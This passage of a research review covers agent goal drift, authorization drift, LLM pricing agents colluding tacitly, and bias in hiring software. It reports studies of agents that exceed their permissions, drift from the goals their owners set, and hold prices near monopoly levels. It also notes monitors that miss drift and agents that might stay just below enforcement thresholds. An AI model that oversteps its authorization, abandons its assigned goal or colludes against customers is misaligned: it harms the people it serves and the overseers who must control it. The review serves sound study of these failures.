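When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 if the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was profit. A more forceful prompt reduced drift considerably, but it was less effective when the agent had to pursue profit first and then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the profit phase, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. Agents were also more likely to keep unsuitable shares they already owned than to buy new unsuitable ones, so a monitor that checks only what an agent does would miss this kind of drift.

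To find the cause, the researchers replaced the whole first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced only the agent's replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of gibberish replies. This suggests that agents drift mainly by copying patterns in their own history, and that distance from the original instruction matters less. Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

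Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the goal of profit and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then let the other models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further from the goal, even though both had kept to it when they started afresh. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it. So a company that switches its agent to a better model may keep the old behaviour if the new model continues from the old model's history.

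In a related test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the goal from maximising profit to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

All these results come from a simulated fund with two sharply opposed goals. In a second setting, where agents prioritised emergency room patients, Menon and colleagues found signs that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the environment.

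### Steps beyond permission

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines authorization drift as a failure in which an agent expands its own permissions while pursuing the user's goal, without any outside instruction to do so. The agent may read data it has no right to see, use a forbidden tool, enlarge the task or continue after it should have stopped. For example, an agent that needs only one contact record to draft an email might also search a manager's mailbox for useful details.

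The word "drift" is misleading here because a single unauthorised step counts as drift even if the agent's behaviour never changes. The tests also last only one session and measure how often an agent oversteps, not whether it oversteps more over time.

One study tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the five Qwen models completed at least 90% of the tasks but overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model that overstepped in fewer than 10% of runs, but it completed only 27% of the tasks. Overstepping was mostly avoidable, since for 86% of the analysed tasks, at least one model finished without it.

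These rates should not be applied to ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt models into overstepping and normally kept a task only if trial models had done so at least twice in eight runs.

How often an agent oversteps again on the same task is more relevant to slow accumulation. Cao and colleagues ran every task four times. On tasks where they overstepped at least once, the three models with the highest rates did so in 83% to 86% of runs on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57% of all runs. If it had been equally likely to overstep on every task, it would have done so at least once in four runs on about 97% of tasks, but it did so on only 66%. The failures were concentrated in particular tasks, so an agent that does one of those tasks every day will probably make the same mistake most days.

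Cao and colleagues did not test memory carried between sessions, so their tests cannot show whether an agent that reads about yesterday's unauthorised search in its notes would treat the search as normal procedure.

### Does drift settle or compound?

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated 847 workflows, in which drift accelerated with use. It combined 12 measures, such as consistency of answers and choice of tools, into a stability index where 1 means perfectly stable. The index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 between the 300th and 400th interactions.

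The simulated systems took a median of 73 interactions to show detectable drift. This number comes from a simulation, so it is weak evidence of when a deployed agent will drift. It also depends on the detection method. The index uses windows of 50 interactions, and a quarter of the workflows had crossed the threshold by interaction 52, almost as soon as the first full window was complete. The acceleration also comes from the simulation, and experiments with real models would have to confirm it.

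Not every experiment has found that drift keeps growing. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much three models' next-word predictions differed from GPT-4.1's as a conversation went on. In one task, a model had to write in a formal style while the user kept asking for something more conversational. In another, the models played customers with a fixed aim, such as booking a flight. The gap fluctuated around a steady level in both tasks.

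Reminders of the original goal lowered that level. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6, and another model rated its answers more highly. The gap sometimes widened again after a reminder, so reminders may need repeating.

These results are evidence against the idea that models inevitably get worse with every turn. But the conversations lasted only 8 to 10 turns, and the models were fairly small. Part of the steady gap may also come from ordinary differences in how two models write, which would be present from the first turn.

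Dongre and colleagues tested whether the gap settles by fitting a line to its change in the next round against its current size. The line slopes downwards if large gaps tend to shrink. In the earlier growth formula, a downward slope means that only part of the gap carries over to the next round.

Random measurement error can make this test misleading. Suppose the true gap grows by 0.1 every turn, but each reading is typically off by 2 in either direction. Over ten turns, a lower reading will tend to follow an unusually high one, so the fitted line will show a strong pull back towards a steady level. After 1,000 turns, the true gap will have grown by 100, which is much larger than the typical error. Researchers therefore need runs long enough to distinguish any steady growth from measurement error.

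Whether drift levels off may depend on whether the agent can still read its original instruction. The instruction remained available in the short conversations, but the summaries in Chen's tests often removed it. An agent that can still read its $50 refund limit may make an occasional mistake and recover. If the limit disappears from its summary and notes, the agent can't use it to correct itself until the owner states it again.

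A better test would give two copies of an agent the same work, one with a clean history and one with a history of drifted behaviour. If drift settles at a level that does not depend on the past, the copies should become more alike. If they stay as different or grow more different, an early error can have a lasting effect. In Menon and colleagues' takeover experiment, which comes close to this test, GPT-5.1 recovered from the bad history, while Qwen3-235B moved further from its goal. The experiment ran for only ten steps after the takeover, too few to show how either model would behave after months of use.

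## Pricing: runaway loops, skewed estimates and tacit collusion

Companies let programs set prices long before they had language-model agents, so the evidence on pricing includes real-world cases as well as experiments. Two programs can react to each other so strongly that their prices run away. One program can estimate values wrongly and repeat the error over thousands of purchases. Several sellers' programs can also keep prices high by responding to one another, which is tacit collusion. Owners have a reason to look for the first two problems because they usually lose money from them, whereas they profit from tacit collusion at their customers' expense.

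### A textbook for $23.7 million

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a developmental biology textbook, on Amazon for $1.7 million and $2.2 million. He tracked the prices and worked out how they were set. Once a day, the cheaper seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just enough to undercut it. The other program then set its price at 1.2706 times the cheaper one. Eisen guessed that the more expensive seller had no copy and planned to buy one from the cheaper seller if an order came in, which would explain the mark-up.

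Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.268, so they rose by 27% a day. Ten rounds took the higher price from $2.2 million on 8 April to $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. At that rate, a price of $100 would have taken 52 rounds to reach the same level. On 19 April the cheaper seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed the problem.

This loop has *a* = 1.268 in the growth formula for feedback, and nothing limits it. It is also emergent behaviour in the strict sense, because neither program's price looks odd against a rival with a fixed price. If the rival's price had stayed at $50, one program would have set a price of $49.92 and the other $63.53. A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb.

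The episode did little harm, since used copies cost about $35 and the price of new ones was absurd. A loop that raised prices by 0.1% a day would take almost two years to double them, and an owner could easily mistake the increase for inflation.

### Zillow's houses

The American property site Zillow ran a business, Zillow Offers, that bought houses, made small repairs and resold them. Its offers relied on computer forecasts of what each house would sell for a few months later. In November 2021 Zillow announced it was closing the business. It had written down the value of its houses by $304 million in the third quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million on houses it would buy in the fourth quarter, and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

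The loss grew quickly because Zillow could buy thousands of houses before resales revealed an error in its forecasts. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 houses, about 740 a week, and sold 3,032.

Forecasts that are right on average can still lead a buyer to overpay. Suppose several houses are each worth $300,000, and the buyer's offers are equally likely to be $280,000, $300,000 or $320,000. Owners who know what their house is worth refuse the lowest offer and accept the other two. The buyer then pays $310,000 on average, which is $10,000 too much, even though the average offer was right. The errors do not cancel out because sellers reject the offers that are too low. Testing the forecasts on the houses actually bought would reveal the problem, which a test on all houses would miss.

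It is unclear how much of Zillow's loss came from its forecasting model. House price growth slowed that summer, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that managers had raised offers above the model's figures to win more houses. In either case, Zillow could have limited its loss by buying more slowly until it had enough resales to check its estimates.

### How sellers can keep prices high without talking

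In the simulated vending business, agents formed cartels by email, but tacit collusion requires no messages. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four language models selling similar products. Each unit costs the seller 1.00. Customers prefer cheaper products, but some stay with a dearer one, and some buy nothing if every price is high. A seller with price pᵢ sells the quantity

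qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

where the sum covers all four sellers, including seller *i*.

| Situation | Profit per seller in each round |
|---|---|
| All four charge the competitive price, 1.33 | 0.08 |
| All four charge the joint-monopoly price, 2.05 | 0.20 |
| One undercuts to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 | 0.34 for the undercutter, 0.08 for each of the others |

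At the competitive price, no seller can gain by changing its price alone. The four sellers earn the most in total at the joint-monopoly price, where each earns 0.20 a round, but any one of them can earn 0.34 by undercutting to 1.50. If the other three then drop to the competitive price and the undercutter has to follow, it earns only 0.08 a round, and two such rounds cost it more than the 0.14 it gained. A seller that expects this response does better to keep the joint-monopoly price. If the others don't respond, the undercutter can go on earning 0.34 a round, so the high price lasts only until one seller tries a lower one.

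Lee measures the result with a collusion index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the joint-monopoly profit, so an average profit of 0.14 gives about 0.5. A negative index can mean that prices are very low or that they are too high even for a monopolist. If all four sellers charged 3.00, most customers would buy nothing and the index would be about −0.4. Some other researchers calculate the index from prices instead of profits, so their figures are not comparable with Lee's.

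### From trial and error to language models

Calvano and colleagues made the idea prominent in 2020 with a two-seller version of this market. Their sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price, given the previous round's prices. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the table with the result. The two programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while before both returned to the high price.

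Such programs learn slowly. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Q-learning sellers until the programs' choices had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds. A shop that changed its prices hourly would need more than 11 years to complete that many rounds.

Language models remove this obstacle because they already have some knowledge of markets. Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of both sellers and told it to maximise long-run profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that prices rose above the competitive level well within the 300 rounds of each run, although no prompt mentioned collusion. Prices came close to the monopoly level when the prompt included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and were clearly lower when it included a statement that undercutting a competitor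 usually increases sales.

### Four models in one market

Lee mainly studied what happens when the sellers use different models. He used the cheapest current model from each of four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), all set to minimum reasoning. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and two short notes it had written to itself. Lee ran every mix of models 20 times for 200 rounds each, and the table covers the last 50 rounds of each run.

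| Models in the market | Average price | Collusion index | Runs in which prices settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
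| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Some of these averages combine very different runs. Sixteen of the all-Gemini runs ended near the monopoly profit, but the other four stayed at 3.00, every Gemini agent's opening price. Sellers in those four runs earned less than half the competitive profit, yet in their notes they described a stable cooperative equilibrium. In the all-GPT markets, prices drifted far above the monopoly level in 14 runs and fell below cost in two. Customers in the all-Gemini and all-GPT markets were worse off on average than they would be under a well-run cartel.

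Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Gemini agents always started at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude agents rarely changed theirs. Markets with two Gemini agents therefore tended to settle at higher prices. The index for two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents was 0.73, compared with an average of 0.48 for the Gemini-only and DeepSeek-only markets. For two Claude and two DeepSeek agents, it was 0.33, compared with an average of 0.52 for the Claude-only and DeepSeek-only markets.

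With one agent of each model, the index fell to 0.02, compared with an average of 0.40 for the four single-model markets. This drop was the only effect of mixing that remained significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixes, and it did so on only one of his two tests.

The agents that held prices up did not gain the most, so an investigator who looked for the highest profits would find the seller that had slightly undercut the others. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. By charging six cents less, the DeepSeek agents drew enough customers to reach a profit index of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini.

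### What the agents see

The same model can produce opposite results in different deployments. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, so two competing sellers should end up charging little more than cost.

In one deployment, the agent saw a full history that included its rival's prices, and it set a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices high, and consumers received 15% of the gains from trade. In the other deployment, the agent saw only a summary of its own results. It gave a probability for each possible price, and a program used those probabilities to draw prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds. Two of these agents soon drove prices close to the competitive level, and consumers received 95% of the gains.

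Bichler and colleagues changed one part at a time in a market like Lee's, but with two sellers, to find out which difference mattered. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the gap between the sellers' prices and the competitive price. Doing both narrowed the gap further, and the complete second deployment removed about 87% of it. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely between them, so the order of these effects is more reliable than their size. Still, a shop owner who adds a feed of competitors' prices could raise prices across a market without changing the model or the prompt.

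Hiding rivals' prices does not reliably keep prices down, though. In one run of the harsher market, only one of the two agents could see its rival's prices. The other learned from its own sales that customers would still buy at high prices, and it raised its prices after its rival did. The market price averaged 0.26, which was lower than the 0.36 in a run where both agents could see prices but roughly twice the competitive level of about 0.13.

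### Are the agents responding to one another?

Sellers may charge high prices without tacitly colluding, because they have never found out that a lower price would earn them more. A little experimentation should then bring prices down, but not if competitors would punish a price cut, because a seller that experiments will learn to stop trying lower prices.

There is good evidence that Q-learning programs punish price cuts. For language models, the best evidence comes from Fish and colleagues, who restarted finished runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with ones expressing worry about starting a price war. The agent then charged more than it had in the original run. Fear of retaliation can therefore raise prices, whether or not any competitor would retaliate.

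The agents' actual responses are less convincing. In Lee's markets, Gemini and Claude agents cut their price after about half of new undercuts in the first 30 rounds. They responded to only about a fifth of later ones, so anyone who undercut them slightly could usually keep the gain. Lee counted any undercut of a cent or more, and a larger cut, such as a drop to 1.50, might have provoked a stronger reaction.

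Fish and colleagues also measured how closely an agent's price followed its rival's price from the previous round, and Garra repeated the measurement with DeepSeek-V3.1. In Garra's results, when the rival's price rose by 1.00, the agent's next price rose by about 0.08 with the prompt that led to high prices and by 0.17 with the prompt that led to low ones, so a strong response to the rival evidently does not guarantee a high price. Fish and colleagues had found the stronger response with the prompt that led to high prices.

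Bichler and colleagues tested a language model once against each of two pricing opponents, and the outcome depended heavily on the opponent. The first was a simple rule that raised its price a step after every sale and lowered it a step after every failure to sell. The language model matched its price from round 3, both made sales, and by round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed. The second was a learning program that calculated what every possible price would have earned. It priced a step or two below the language model and took 71% of the profit. The language model kept its price high for about 200 rounds before lowering it.

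Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, show mathematically how prices can stay high without any threat. Their sellers estimate demand from their own past prices and sales and ignore their competitors. In one of their examples, a seller's average sales are

sales = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

and there are no costs. The competitive price is then 1.56 and the joint-monopoly price 2.08. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and sell 1.42 units each. Raising the price by 1.00 would really cost a seller 1 unit of sales. If the seller's estimate is 0.79 units instead, 1.80 looks like the best possible price. As long as it stays close to 1.80, random variation in demand can hide the error. Almost any price in this range can seem best to a seller with a suitably wrong estimate.

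When such sellers experiment less and less over time, prices can settle near the competitive level, near the monopoly level or in between, depending on chance. Wu and Zeevi prove that prices reach the competitive level if the sellers never stop experimenting, or if at least one of them takes competitors' prices into account. Bichler and colleagues' language models, by contrast, charged more when they could see the rival's price. The two results need not conflict, because Wu and Zeevi's sellers use competitors' prices only to estimate demand and choose the best price for the next round, while a language model can also use them to work out how the rival will react.

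Lee's late rounds seem to fit Wu and Zeevi's account better than a cartel enforced by threats, since the agents had almost stopped changing their prices and rarely responded when undercut. But they may have avoided experimenting because it could start a price war, so both explanations could be partly right. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by replacing one seller with a script that cuts its price to 1.50 for ten rounds. If the other sellers retaliate and later return to the high price, they are colluding tacitly, whereas if they carry on as before, they are only failing to explore.

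### Would it happen in a real market?

Real sellers differ in more than their choice of model. Keppo and colleagues paired agents with different goals, information and methods, mostly using a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. They ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds and compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, so the last column gives the gap recalculated for the actual number of sellers, using the standard formula for this kind of market.

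| Sellers | Price | Above 1.47 | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, the other does not | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller | 1.78 | 21% | 21% |
| One agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | 8% |
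| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile and that adding sellers breaks it up. Differences in patience and information did reduce prices considerably, but the corrected figures weaken the claim about the number of sellers. Three agents charged exactly the joint-monopoly price for three sellers, and four agents priced as far above the competitive level as two did. Five agents never settled on a common price, and the 15% figure is based on the lowest of their five prices in the final round.

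Collusion between GPT-5-mini agents was also less fragile. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. The gap fell to 36% when one agent cared only about immediate profit and to 42% when one could not see its rival's prices, so the collusion is better described as weaker under these conditions than as fragile. Customers also can't count on lower prices when sellers buy their models from different companies, since most of the mixes Lee tested made no clear difference.

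These markets have constant costs, simulated customers and no new competitors. For evidence from real markets, economists usually turn to German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from about 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not after only one had. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, though they should have if the software had merely become better at judging what drivers would pay.

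The study's findings fit tacit collusion well but do not prove it. Nobody published a list of adopters, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station changed its prices. They could not inspect the software or test how it would respond to a price cut. The study also predates today's language models. As Lee notes, other research found that a single seller with faster pricing technology can raise prices for everyone, so two adopters may not always be needed.

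### Telling agents not to collude

The simplest remedy is to instruct agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with outside enforcement. In its market, two companies make the same two products and choose how much of each to produce. They can collude by dividing the market, with each company leaving one product to the other. The researchers did 90 runs under each set of rules and graded each run from 0 to 4 by how far production was divided beyond the competitive level.

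Without rules, half the runs reached the most severe grade. With a written ban in the prompt, 44% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third version, a program monitored the companies' output and could issue warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit and temporary suspensions. In that version, 5.6% of runs reached that grade.

Enforcement had a built-in advantage because the program fined companies for dividing the market, which is also what the researchers measured. Enforcement was also heavy, with 427 fines and 303 warnings, and some penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. The experiment did not test whether an agent might learn to stay just below the program's thresholds.

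When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents in their market not to collude, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, far below the competitive price and barely above the cost of 1.00. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested GPT-5 Mini, but its average grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the written ban, so the model alone cannot explain why the results differ. One possible reason is that an agent with a single price can avoid collusion simply by lowering it, while an agent with two products may treat leaving one of them to its rival as ordinary specialisation.

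Garra tested a warning, a financial penalty and an extra competitor in one market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, running each combination seven times. The table gives average prices for the two prompts that Fish and colleagues used.

| Measure | Prompt that warns against undermining profit | Prompt that mentions undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning that somebody is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 1.45 |
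| Penalty for overcharging | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Extra seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 |

The competitive price was 1.47, or 1.38 with the extra seller. The penalty equalled the estimated chance of detection multiplied by the total amount a seller had overcharged so far. Agents didn't know the formula and saw only their reduced profits, but that was enough to bring the average price close to the competitive level.

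The extra seller had the largest effect, but part of it was ordinary competition, since a third shop takes customers from the other two. A regulator also cannot easily create a new seller. The prompt also had a large effect, as unregulated agents with the second prompt charged less than penalised agents with the first. But owners have no financial reason to choose the prompt that earns them less, and outsiders cannot easily check which one they use.

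### Shared software and independent agents

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, so shared pricing software is easier to challenge than independent agents. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice objected to the software's use of private data from competing landlords, and published a proposed settlement in 2026. Prosecutors in such a case can point to contracts, a common supplier and information that competitors would not normally share. The agents in Lee's market had none of these. They saw only public prices and were not told to cooperate, so their owners might well have broken no law even where customers paid a monopoly price.

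RealPage still faces other cases. According to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that four states and the District of Columbia can seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but cannot claim damages for their residents because earlier settlements with renters cover those claims.

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. That figure covers agents of all kinds, but if the market for pricing agents is similarly concentrated, many competing sellers will use models from the same few companies. The Autorité considers it too early to predict how the sector will develop. It recommends that public authorities fully apply existing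 rules, and that companies adopt open standards and make it easier for customers to switch.

New York State went further and banned landlords from setting rents with software that lets them coordinate prices. RealPage sued, and a federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked part of the law. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to win its argument that the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. The state's attorney general asked the court to reconsider, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage opposes the request.

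The case could affect more than rents, because a rule about what pricing software may recommend can be challenged as a restriction on speech. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, expects similar challenges to laws on personalised pricing, in which a seller uses a customer's data to set that customer's price.

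## Hiring: small gaps that add up across stages, employers and years

Employers seldom learn how good the people they rejected were, so regulators and researchers usually look for hiring bias by comparing the pass rates of different groups. Small differences in these rates can add up across the stages of one hiring process, across employers that use the same software, and across years, though the evidence is weakest for growth over years.

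Most of the software in these studies only scores or ranks applicants, so it is at most one part of an AI agent.

### Gaps that multiply across stages

The usual American yardstick is the four-fifths rule. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate (the share of its applicants who pass) divided by that of the group that passes most often. A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. According to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, also requires the difference to be statistically significant. The test statistic, which must reach 1.96, is

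z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups together. Adverse impact can start an investigation, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs at a company. At every stage, 50% of the remaining applicants from group A pass, compared with 45% of those from group B.

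| Stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Ratio at this stage | Ratio for the process so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screen | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Test | 250 | 203 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Interview | 125 | 91 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it, with a ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. Three equal stages would each need a ratio of about 0.93 for the whole process to pass. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of applicants. Here z is about 2.4, but with 500 applicants per group it would be 1.7, and an auditor could not rule out chance.

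Real gaps may differ between stages. If the résumé screen and the test penalise the same trait, the first stage will remove most people with that trait, and the second gap may be smaller. Under federal guidelines, employers should start by checking the whole process, which would reveal the problem in this example. A software vendor that supplies only the test would see a ratio of 0.90 and have no reason for concern.

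A group's share of candidates can shrink at each stage of hiring. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications for business and data analysis jobs at a large American company. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants, about 9% of those interviewed and less than 5% of those hired. Compared with everyone else, they were roughly 0.7 times as likely to get an interview and, once interviewed, at most about half as likely to join the company. People made the decisions at both stages. These figures do not adjust for qualifications, so they do not show how much of the gap was due to bias.

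### Four years of live screening

The largest body of evidence from live use comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database, and the model recommended applicants whose results resembled the employees'. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

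Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of 0.90 is the same as at each stage of the example and satisfies the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and by that measure 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. The corresponding figures for Asian applicants were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

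This did not show in the overall average because positions with small or reversed gaps offset those with large ones. If Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions had passed as often as the most successful group, pymetrics would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people. These numbers probably understate the total, since most applicants did not report their race.

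The gaps appeared even though the games did not obviously reveal race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. But Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could establish that selection rates were unequal but not how much of the difference relevant qualifications would explain.

### The same people rejected by many employers

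When many employers use the same software, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, it can make the same mistake about an applicant at each of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that take turns hiring the best remaining candidate, using either a private ranking or an algorithm available to all of them. The firms can end up with worse employees when they all use the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any private ranking, because separate rankings are less likely to repeat the same mistake.

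In the pymetrics records, 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected every time. The models rejected about 42% of applications, so if every decision had been independent and equally strict, only about 3% of those people (0.418⁴) would have been rejected all four times. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected every time. In a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues still found more people rejected every time than independent decisions would produce.

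Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly once could be judged on those results by every employer they applied to in that time. Different companies also shared 42 of the models.

But employers who judged applicants separately would still tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues address this with data from a field experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections there were about as common as chance predicts. However, Kline and colleagues had made the invented applicants equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would normally lead employers to reject the same people. It therefore remains unclear how much of the pymetrics excess came from sharing a vendor.

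Bommasani and colleagues tested 495 models on 939 applicants, and every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But an applicant would have to apply for about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that shared software does not leave more people without work. If there are 80 jobs and 100 candidates, 20 people miss out whether the employers use one algorithm or many. An applicant rejected by the first firm may also still be hired by the next, because the best candidates have already taken jobs. This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, provided that employers fill all their jobs. It is weaker for software with a fixed pass mark, since an applicant who scores below the mark fails regardless of who else is left.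 It also matters whether the same 20 people lose in every round. If they do, they may go without work for years, while separate judgements would spread shorter spells of unemployment over more people.

Switching vendors may not bring much variety if their software relies on similar language models. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine models from several companies score 500 candidates. The models' rankings had an average correlation of about 0.91, where 1 means complete agreement, so an applicant who does badly with one model will probably do badly with the others. The researchers deliberately included strong and moderate matches for each job, which makes agreement easier, and the models may often have been right.

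### Résumés that differ only in the name

To separate bias from differences in qualifications, researchers send out pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with distinctively White names 50% more often than those with distinctively Black names. The later experiment by Kline and colleagues found a gap of 2.1 percentage points. About 24% of applications got a response, so the ratio of the two groups' response rates was a little over 0.9, which would pass the four-fifths rule at a single stage.

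Early tests on AI models found similar or larger preferences. Wilson and Caliskan, cited in *BiasLab* (2026), found that models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases and never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

Newer models produce different results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) showed each of 14 language models about 24,000 pairs of candidates for real American job advertisements. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether the employer should call each candidate. The table gives the difference in "yes" rates for five of the models, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White or male names, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black or female names.

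| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model with a statistically significant preference for White or male names. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black or female names. The largest gaps in that direction were 3.01 points for Black names with Llama-3.1-8B and 5.80 points for female names with Claude 3 Haiku.

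Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the trend's starting point rests on a single model. The average can also hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The size of the gap implies that the White-named candidate won about 1,460 of these and the Black-named candidate about 2,180. If the two numbers had been equal, the average would have shown no gap, even though thousands of decisions would still have depended on a name.

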